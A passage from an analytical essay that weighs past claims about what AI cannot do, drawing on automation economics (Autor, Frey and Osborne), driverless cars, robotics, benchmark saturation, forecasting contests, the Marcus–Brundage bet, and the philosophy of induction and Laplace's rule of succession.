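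American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this well. From the 1970s, work shifted from routine to non-routine tasks, mostly in industries that were adopting computers quickly. The same industries had shifted little in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The model could account for about 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

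Autor and colleagues carefully hedged their claim about the limits of automation. They wrote that the need for explicit instructions seemed a binding constraint "at present", and they mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development. One of their two everyday examples of a non-routine task was reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Banks had been using neural networks for that since the 1990s, so the example was already doubtful when they published it.

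Their other example was driving through city traffic, which Levy and Murnane developed in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* recounts that they placed information-processing tasks on a spectrum. Approving a mortgage is near one end, because a credit score largely reduces it to a rule. Turning left across oncoming traffic is near the other, because the driver has to interpret many images and sounds at once and judge what everyone else will do.

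Six years later Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) reports that Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, still expected safe left turns to take another five to ten years to perfect. He thought the hardest part was predicting what other people were thinking. Both reports can be true, because a car can make many left turns before anyone trusts it to make them without a driver.

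### What learning from examples removes

In a 2014 paper, Autor named the constraint "Polanyi's paradox" and described two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until the task needs no tacit knowledge. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, navigated by reading stickers on the floor. Autor thought Google's car also relied on this approach, because it compared what it sensed with very detailed maps. He likened it to a train on invisible tracks.

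The other way is machine learning. To get a network to read handwritten digits, engineers train it on thousands of images that people have labelled. The labellers don't have to explain what makes a 7 a 7. This contradicts the premise that a programmer must state the rules.

Autor reported that some researchers expected machine learning to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Autor found the tools of 2014 inconsistent and thought the remaining obstacles were very large. He had identified the method that would overcome his paradox but underestimated how well it would handle language. The worry about exceptions has held up better, especially in driving.

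Machine learning requires data that cover the situations the machine will face. People had already written trillions of words that developers could use for training, but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers as they fold a shirt. Learning also requires a way to tell better results from worse ones. A proof checker provides this for mathematics, and people can provide it for essays by choosing the better of two drafts, without explaining why. Finally, users have to tolerate errors, because a learned rule isn't guaranteed to work in new cases.

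The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks predicted what hand-written programs could do, but it predicts much less about systems that learn. A network trained to read cheques contains many learned numbers, not a rule that an engineer could have written down. One could defend the old claim by saying that reading cheques was routine all along, but if economists reclassify each task as routine once a machine does it, the claim that machines do only routine tasks can never be proved wrong.

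### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to replace the old boundary with a new one. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that with enough data it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks":

- perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room;
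- creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable;
- social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

Polanyi's problem appears in two of these. Frey and Osborne thought that a computer could easily produce novelty, and that the main obstacle to creativity was stating our values clearly enough to encode them. They thought social tasks were hard largely because people struggle to articulate their common-sense knowledge. Training on text and on people's preferences later got around both obstacles to a considerable extent, because neither method requires anyone to spell out the values or the common sense.

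To estimate how many jobs were at risk, they first met with machine learning researchers and labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

Next they took nine ratings for each occupation from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs require. The ratings covered the bottlenecks and included finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the ratings, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 0.7 employed 47 percent of American workers, those between 0.3 and 0.7 employed 19 percent, and those below 0.3 employed 33 percent.

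The model reproduced the hand labels well. In repeated tests on labels it hadn't seen, it had about an 89 percent chance of ranking an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0. But this shows only that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern. If they were too optimistic about robots in all 70 cases, the model's predictions for the other 632 occupations would have been too optimistic as well.

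The 47 percent in *The Future of Employment* is the share of jobs it calls "potentially automatable" over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". The paper does not predict how many of those jobs would disappear, though people often quote the figure as a forecast of job losses. The estimate also depends on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual workers' tasks. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do, since two people with the same job title may have quite different tasks. They estimated that 9 percent of jobs across 21 developed countries were at high risk.

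### The 2023 reappraisal

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne's *Generative AI and the Future of Work* reconsidered each bottleneck in light of GPT-4. They conceded that AI might now replace people in many remote social tasks, and noted that Walmart was already using it to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They expected face-to-face work to remain human, because trust often depends on meeting someone and language models have no bodies.

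On creativity, they distinguished between recombining existing ideas and making conceptual leaps. They thought AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They reasoned that it is hard to say what to optimise for when the goal is something entirely new.

Mathematics is a good test of this reason because a proof can contain a new idea and still be easy to check. GPT-5.5 Pro's repeated disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture and Claude's discovery of the algorithm behind the faster 3SUM method are both evidence against the general claim that AI can't make conceptual leaps. Neither result contradicts the narrower point about feedback, because the researchers could check both answers, whereas nobody has an equivalent test for whether a film is great.

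Frey and Osborne also suggested that language models might never get much better than they were in 2023, partly because developers were running short of training text. The mathematical results show that this was wrong. Their overall conclusion, that the bottlenecks would persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs", is harder to judge. They didn't specify what would count as a breakthrough, so a defender could say that whatever overcame a bottleneck was one.

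They were most cautious about physical work. A fatal accident, unlike a bad paragraph, can't be undone, and driving involves too many rare events for the training data to cover. They expected automation to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses over the coming years.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Automated driving has progressed faster than that. By June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company found that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November they were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where they often have to turn left.

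Waymo made this comparison itself, and it is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison of fatal crashes. But that much driving is enough to refute any claim that a computer cannot cope with city traffic because nobody can state the rules.

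Rare events are still a problem for driverless cars. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

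One person driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 20,000 years to drive as far as Waymo's cars had. Yet most people would understand what a line of patrol cars means the first time they saw one. So the cars have a better average record than people but sometimes make mistakes that few people would make, and regulators judge the kind of mistake as well as the rate. Frey and Osborne's statement that "we cannot accept mistakes" was too strong for city streets, where passengers and regulators accept some, but it describes the freeway ban fairly well.

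### Robots that handle objects

The roboticist Hans Moravec said in 1988 that it was easier to make computers score like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is still true, though robots have improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate.

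Whether 96 percent is enough depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that handled one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. These failures may hardly matter if the robot notices a dropped part and picks it up again, but if each one stops the line, the factory still needs someone standing by. *The Future of Employment* had listed recovery from failure as a separate challenge for this reason. A production line is also far more orderly than a home, so the trial is weak evidence about whether a robot could clear up a child's bedroom.

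In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This refutes the claim that a language model cannot control a body at all. But no employer would accept a 39% failure rate, and a simulation leaves out much of the friction and clutter of a real room.

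### Doing the task and replacing the worker

A machine that can do a task may still be too unreliable or expensive to replace the person who does it, or the law may not allow it to. *The Future of Employment* predicted the spread of robots such as Baxter, which cost $22,000 and learned a movement when a worker guided its arms through it. Baxter did what its makers promised within a limited range, but too few factories bought it, and the company that made it closed in 2018. Freeway driving is an example of the legal obstacle, and radiology shows that a job can survive even when software does one of its central tasks well.

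A machine can replace a worker without learning the worker's skill, so a list of skills that machines lack is a poor guide to which jobs are safe. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Electric lamps first made the job easy enough for children, and then substations switched on whole streets at once. Autor and colleagues note that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they couldn't make polite conversation.

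On ability alone, the bottlenecks of 2013 now look like this:

| Bottleneck | Standing in 2026 | Main obstacle left |
|---|---|---|
| Social tasks in text | Largely fell | Errors that damage trust |
| Social tasks in person | Remains | No body, and people's preference for people |
| Creative work that recombines existing ideas | Largely fell | Disagreement about quality |
| New ideas that someone can check | Fell in parts of mathematics | Reliability on problems in general |
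| New ideas with no agreed test | Open | Feedback |
| Perception in traffic | Moved from ordinary driving to rare events | Exceptions and regulators' permission |
| Handling objects in factories | Moved from single movements to reliability | Failures and cost |
| Handling objects in cluttered homes | Remains | Data and variety |

The entry for social tasks in text rests partly on the test that Frey and Osborne used. In 2013 they cited the failure of chatbots to pass as human to judges. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a language model for five minutes and then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

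Automation also came in an unexpected order. *The Future of Employment* predicted a first wave in transport, office support and factory production, followed by a plateau until engineers overcame the bottlenecks in creative and social work. Instead, software that could write essays, draw pictures and hold a conversation reached the public while driverless taxis still served only a few cities. There was a huge supply of examples of creative and conversational work, and a bad draft did little harm, though such work had seemed safe because nobody could state its rules. In truck driving, which had seemed more exposed, errors do the most harm in the rarest situations, which also have the fewest examples.

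## How long have declared challenges taken to fall?

Frey and Osborne got the order of automation wrong, but they gave few dates, so their timing is hard to judge. Declared challenges are easier to time because each has a starting date and a test for whether machines have met it.

| Challenge | Set | Met | Test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1957 | May 1997 | Six-game match | 40 years |
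| Beat a top Go professional | July 1997 | March 2016 | Five-game match | 19 years |
| ImageNet (recognising photographs) | 2010 | 2015 | Fewer errors than a trained person | 5 years |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 2011 | 2019 | 90 percent correct | 8 years |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | June 2016 | January 2018 | Exact-match score above people's | 19 months |
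| GLUE (nine language tasks) | April 2018 | June 2019 | Score above people's | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE (harder language tasks) | May 2019 | January 2021 | Score above people's | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | November 2019 | December 2024 | 85 percent, with no limit on cost | 5 years |
| MATH (competition problems) | March 2021 | September 2024 | 90 percent, a gold medallist's score | 3½ years |
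| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | September 2026 | Nearly every problem solved | 14 months |
| Compete with the best human forecasters | 2025 | 2026, disputed | No significant difference in accuracy | About 1 year |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | December 2024 | Open | Eight of ten, decided by judges | 23 months so far |

Each interval depends on when one starts and stops counting. The 40 years for chess begin with Simon's forecast that a computer would be champion within ten years. Counting from 1980, when the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion, gives 17 years. The end date matters just as much for MATH, where a model passed 50 percent after only 15 months.

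The interval for Go begins with a remark by the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the New York Times a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory that Go might take a hundred years or more. The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki had earlier offered more than a million dollars for a program that could beat a strong young player, and the offer expired unclaimed in 2000. A review that year would have listed Go as a challenge that computers had not yet met.

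### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 with 48 unpublished problems whose answers software can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13 percent. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

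OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't suggest that this gave it an unfair advantage. The model solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, though the difference isn't statistically significant with so few problems.

The test also changed during this period. Epoch AI corrected its grading of Tier 4 in January 2026, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. In June it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Errors may therefore have affected up to 19 of the original 48 problems, and some earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. The rise from 5 to 98 percent is far too large for these corrections to explain, but the two figures come from slightly different tests. A model that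 scores 98 percent on the remaining 41 problems has missed one.

### Forecasting as a challenge

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions". A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this was probably true at the time, but that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. His original claim was about the models of 2025, so strictly speaking it wasn't refuted.

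De Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind when they solved open mathematical problems. He still thinks they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living, but he now considers that knowledge less important for forecasting. A model can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can look up evidence where a person would have to rely on judgement. He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in whether they succeed.

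The best direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
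| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the two sides are equal, but it limits how far apart they can be. For the spring round, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes a gap close to that of 2025. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the summer.

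ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also shows a tie. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those.

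A more serious objection to the ForecastBench result is that the systems may just be copying prediction markets. Many of the questions come from these markets, and the systems can see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and says nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than copy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake too, but an independent analysis supports the objection. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

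Answering conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, is still an open challenge for AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the experts he spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

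The most prominent open challenge is a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for new novels.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without unsupported claims.
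4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
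10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would have to be at least 91 percent sure of winning to expect to break even. Three failures would lose him the bet, so AI must do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it does all the others.

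*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Nobody seems to have published a task-by-task rebuttal. An early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Yet the site's users put the chance of AI passing before 2030 at 99 percent for the novel task and 90 percent for the proof task.

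Marcus's remark and the bet use different standards. The judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. So it may be true both that no AI has passed any of the tests and that some of the tasks would already satisfy the judges.

The proof task is the most likely candidate. Claude has already verified the main results of the 3SUM paper in Lean, and Marcus and Brundage made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, or close to it, so success with a single paper is well short of the requirement.

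The evidence on video games is weaker. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games. According to a post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the model did better than people on 96 percent of the levels. Commercial video games are much longer and more varied. Marcus calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Whether AI has completed the discovery task depends on what the judges count. Marcus made his remark before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved too much human guidance to qualify.

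Ordinary paid work is another open challenge. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25 percent when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

### Why the solved cases mislead

Averaging how long the solved challenges lasted makes challenges seem to fall faster than they do, because the slowest ones are still open and aren't counted. Suppose five challenges fell after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years, and five others are still open after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. The median for the solved challenges is 2 years, but four of the open ones have already lasted at least that long.

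The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, lets us include challenges that are still open. For each age at which a challenge fell, we calculate what share of the challenges known to have lasted until then survived past it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the estimated proportion still open at that age.

| Age in years | Known to have lasted until then | Fell | Share that survived | Estimated proportion still open |
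|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

The second row starts with seven challenges because two fell after a year and another is only a year old, so we can't know whether it will last two years. The median is 5 years, the first age at which the estimate drops to half or less.

Ten cases are too few for a reliable answer. If the challenge that fell after five years were still open at that age, the estimate would never drop below 55 percent and there would be no median. The method also assumes that the open challenges are as likely to fall as others of the same age, which isn't true if researchers have lost interest in them. It can't include challenges that everyone has forgotten, so applying it to a list of famous ones, like the table at the start of this section, would give a number that looks precise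 but isn't reliable.

Researchers often lose interest in benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision, and only 51 percent had results from three or more dates. Any of the rest may be unsolved because it is hard or because hardly anyone tried it.

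Ott and colleagues also grouped 1,079 records of best scores over time by their shape. About 43 percent rose fairly steadily, 35 percent levelled off early, and 22 percent stayed nearly flat and then jumped. A long period without progress is therefore a poor reason to expect none in the future, though many scores did stay flat after levelling off, at least while people were still recording results.

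### Are the intervals shrinking?

Chess and Go took decades to fall, while most later challenges fell within five years. Some of this decline appears only because the list leaves out unsolved challenges. A challenge set in 2024 can be on the list by December 2026 only if it fell in less than three years. Suppose half of all challenges take one year to solve and the other half take ten, regardless of when they are set. The solved challenges from 2010 would average 5.5 years and those from 2023 only one, even though solving times had not changed.

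A fairer comparison would measure what share of the challenges set in each period fell within, say, two years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent data. It examined 60 language benchmarks and found 29 saturated. The saturated share was 43 percent for benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent for those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

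Older benchmarks have had much longer to saturate, so such a small difference might mean that newer ones saturate faster. But Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers still use. Developers tend to drop a benchmark once it no longer distinguishes between their models, so many old, quickly saturated ones may be missing from the sample.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the statistical noise, so a benchmark can be saturated even if AI hasn't mastered the task. By their formula, a test with 1,000 questions would count if the best model scored 30 percent and the fifth 26 percent. The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on the formula's settings. The study sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only about a fifth of them stayed in the same band when the researchers changed how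 the formula treats the number of questions, although the ranking remained similar.

The intervals may also be shorter because people now set challenges closer to what AI can already do. The language benchmarks fit this explanation. The best systems were less than 20 points behind people when GLUE and SuperGLUE appeared, while no chess program in 1957 was that close to the champion.

It doesn't fit FrontierMath as well. The best scores on MATH and FrontierMath's Tier 4 both started at around 5 percent. MATH took three and a half years to fall, while Tier 4, which has much harder problems, took 14 months. That is fairly good evidence that progress in mathematics sped up, but two benchmarks in one subject can't show that it sped up elsewhere. Software can also check the answers to both, which makes it easier to train models on similar problems. Marcus suspects that recent models do best in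 subjects where answers can be checked this way.

### Did passing the test mean having the ability?

The Winograd schemas were supposed to require common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Models first scored above 90 percent on the original set in 2019. The same year, researchers built a larger set called WinoGrande and removed questions that could be answered from word associations. The best model scored 79 percent on it, compared with 94 percent for people, so the original test had overstated what the models could do.

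In 2017, Jia and Liang used an altered version of SQuAD to show that it had a similar weakness. A few months later, models beat people on the original version. This refuted the claim that no machine could match people's SQuAD scores, but not the claim that machines read less well than people.

A test's rules can affect the result as much as its questions do. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it and 99 percent with a different set-up. Whether it has met that challenge depends on whether the software counts as part of the system.

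FrontierMath has better support, because models have also solved problems that no person had solved. But most open problems are still beyond them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. They asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had missed one problem in Tier 4, solved two of the 68 (3 percent).

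Tests that require full proofs of new results also leave more room for failure than Tier 4, which requires only answers. The First Proof project uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In June 2026 the best system solved six out of ten (Castelvecchi 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the October procedure, which was stricter than a single score. Each system got one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees graded the proofs separately for correctness, clarity of writing and credit to earlier work.

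## Do past refutations count against a new claim?

According to the argument from the record, the next claim about AI's limits will probably fail because AI has already refuted earlier ones. Philosophers of science have long debated an argument of the same form, in which the failure of past theories is a reason to doubt present ones.

### The pessimistic induction

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that were once successful but turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces the list, which includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the fluid theory of heat that Carnot believed in, and the ether that supposedly carried light waves. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen about things that don't. If six out of seven successful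 past theories were false, today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction.

The physiologist Charles Richet had already drawn the opposite lesson from history in 1895, when critics were calling science bankrupt. He concluded that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will never answer it. His example was the colouring matter of blood, which Jean Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas tried and failed to isolate in 1823. They declared it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Forty years later scientists had isolated and analysed it, and we now call it haemoglobin. The example shows that one failed search proves little, but it doesn't show how often such claims turn out to be wrong.

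### The base rate objection

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that a long list of successful but false theories doesn't show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose scientists have proposed 125 theories, of which 5 are true. Four of the 5 true theories succeed, but only 24 of the 120 false ones do. Success is then a fairly good sign of truth, yet successful false theories outnumber successful true ones by six to one, the ratio Laudan guessed. The record is bad because few of the proposed theories were true, and true theories may be more common today.

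Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare this to a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. They also compare past theories to balls poured from one urn into another. Even random draws from the second urn are evidence about the first only if both contain the same mixture.

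Magnus and Callender's "Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy" concludes that philosophers should give up "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories and make "retail" arguments about particular ones. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of specific experiments, not because most theories about atoms had turned out to be true.

Other philosophers defend the pessimistic induction or reject this way of framing it. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, reads Laudan as attacking the inference from success to truth, not as predicting that present theories will fail. He also doubts that anyone can define the set of false, unsuccessful theories that Lewis's calculation needs, since it could include every published proposal or only those of eminent scientists. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, thinks nobody should have taken the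 statistical versions seriously. He treats the history as a challenge to anyone who believes current theories, and points out that we can extend a pattern to the next case only if we have no reason to think that case is different.

A more recent dispute is about whether a base rate can come from a single field of research. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 to estimate a new theory's chance of success from the share of earlier theories in its field that succeeded. They also showed that

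share of true theories ≥ share of successful theories − rate at which false theories succeed

If 60 percent of a field's theories succeed, and false ones succeed at most 10 percent of the time, at least half of the field's theories must be true. Florian Boge asked why the success of other theories should be evidence about a new one. We might not trust an unknown weather forecaster in ancient Greece just because other forecasters had done fairly well. In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Nyström (2025) argues that Boge's objections fail and that a rough range for the success rate may be enough. But he grants that when a field has few cases, the answer depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

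### What carries over to limit claims

Claims about AI's limits are easier to check than theories. Nobody can directly observe that a theory is true, so philosophers argue about whether a theory's success is a sign that it's true. But if a claim about AI's limits names a clear test, anyone can see when a machine passes it. If AI has refuted 30 percent of a complete set of past claims, that figure is the base rate, and Lewis's objection doesn't affect it.

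His objection does apply to the stronger conclusion that critics' reasons are worthless. Critics often argue that a task is beyond machines because every attempt has failed. We can judge this reasoning by its track record, as we judge instruments and informants. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, calls this a second-order induction. But we need the whole record. If we replace "true theory" with "real limit" and "success" with "a long run of failed attempts" in Lewis's example, six out of seven long runs of failure end in a refutation, even though such runs are four times as likely when the limit is real as when it isn't.

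The problem of the two urns applies fully here. A count of old claims is evidence about new ones only if the proportion of sound claims has stayed about the same.

A wholesale argument would lower our confidence in every limit claim by the same amount, whether the claim is that no engine can beat Carnot's limit or that no computer will write a great novel. A retail argument assesses each claim separately. The Carnot claim is derived from stated premises, and the number of failed predictions about computers has no bearing on it.

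Another problem is what the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy. In an example that Saatsi recounts, a company's ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might infer that most of the board will be gone within a year, but perhaps one seat has changed hands 240 times while the other nine members have stayed. Saatsi argues that this doesn't damage Laudan's argument, because its conclusion isn't about the future, but the argument from the record is a prediction and so is vulnerable. Models beat people's scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE within about three years, but all three tests were about language, so the results are little evidence of whether a robot will fold a stranger's laundry.

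### Twenty refutations out of twenty

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record into a probability for the next case. If *s* out of *n* past cases had some feature, the probability that the next one will have it is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, describe the version for unbroken runs as the oldest account of its kind after that of Thomas Bayes. Laplace treated every possible underlying rate *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. A rate of *p* produces *n* refutations in a row with probability *pⁿ*, so we average the possible rates using *pⁿ* as the weight:

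∫ *pⁿ*⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫ *pⁿ* d*p* = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Suppose someone remembers 20 claims about the limits of AI, and AI has refuted all of them. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next claim will be refuted with probability 21/22, or about 95 percent. But the chance that the next 100 will all be refuted is only 21/121, or about 17 percent, so an unbroken record of this length would not justify the advice to "never bet against deep learning".

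The figure also falls if the refutations share causes. Perhaps all 20 came from three developments: faster computers that could search through more moves, networks trained on huge collections of examples, and models trained on problems with checkable answers. If we count each development once, the rule gives 4/5, or 80 percent, and it gives 2/3 if a single development led to all 20.

These lower figures apply when refuting a new claim would take another, unrelated development. The claim may be much more likely to fail if one of the existing developments could also overcome the new obstacle. Past refutations that share a cause are weaker evidence about unfamiliar obstacles, but they can be stronger evidence about familiar ones.

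Most of the rule's assumptions fail for remembered limit claims:

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Every case has one of two outcomes | No. Many claims are still open or name no test |
| The cases are independent, given the underlying rate | No. A few developments explain many refutations |
| Every claim has the same chance of failing, including the new one | No. A vague guess and a proved theorem differ greatly |
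| The outcome doesn't affect which cases we know about | No. People remember refuted claims better |
| All underlying rates are equally likely beforehand | This is a choice, and it matters most when there are few cases |

Zabell (1989) describes the first condition, a repeatable experiment with two possible outcomes, and Norton notes that Laplace assumed independence. It is especially damaging that the fourth assumption fails, because someone who hears only about refuted claims will see 20 refuted out of 20, whatever the true rate of refutation is.

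The last assumption can change the answer considerably. Suppose a person starts out believing that limit claims usually hold, as firmly as if they had already seen eight hold and two fail. After 20 refutations, they should put the chance that the next claim fails at 22/30, or 73 percent. After three, they should put it at only 5/13, or 38 percent, compared with Laplace's 80 percent. Correcting for shared causes therefore makes the answer depend much more on the starting opinion.

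A list fixed in advance avoids the memory problem, because nobody chose the tasks after seeing AI succeed at them. By early 2023, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, so the rule gives 11/34, or 32 percent. The tasks still aren't independent, since better language models helped with several of them.

### One claim in three reference classes

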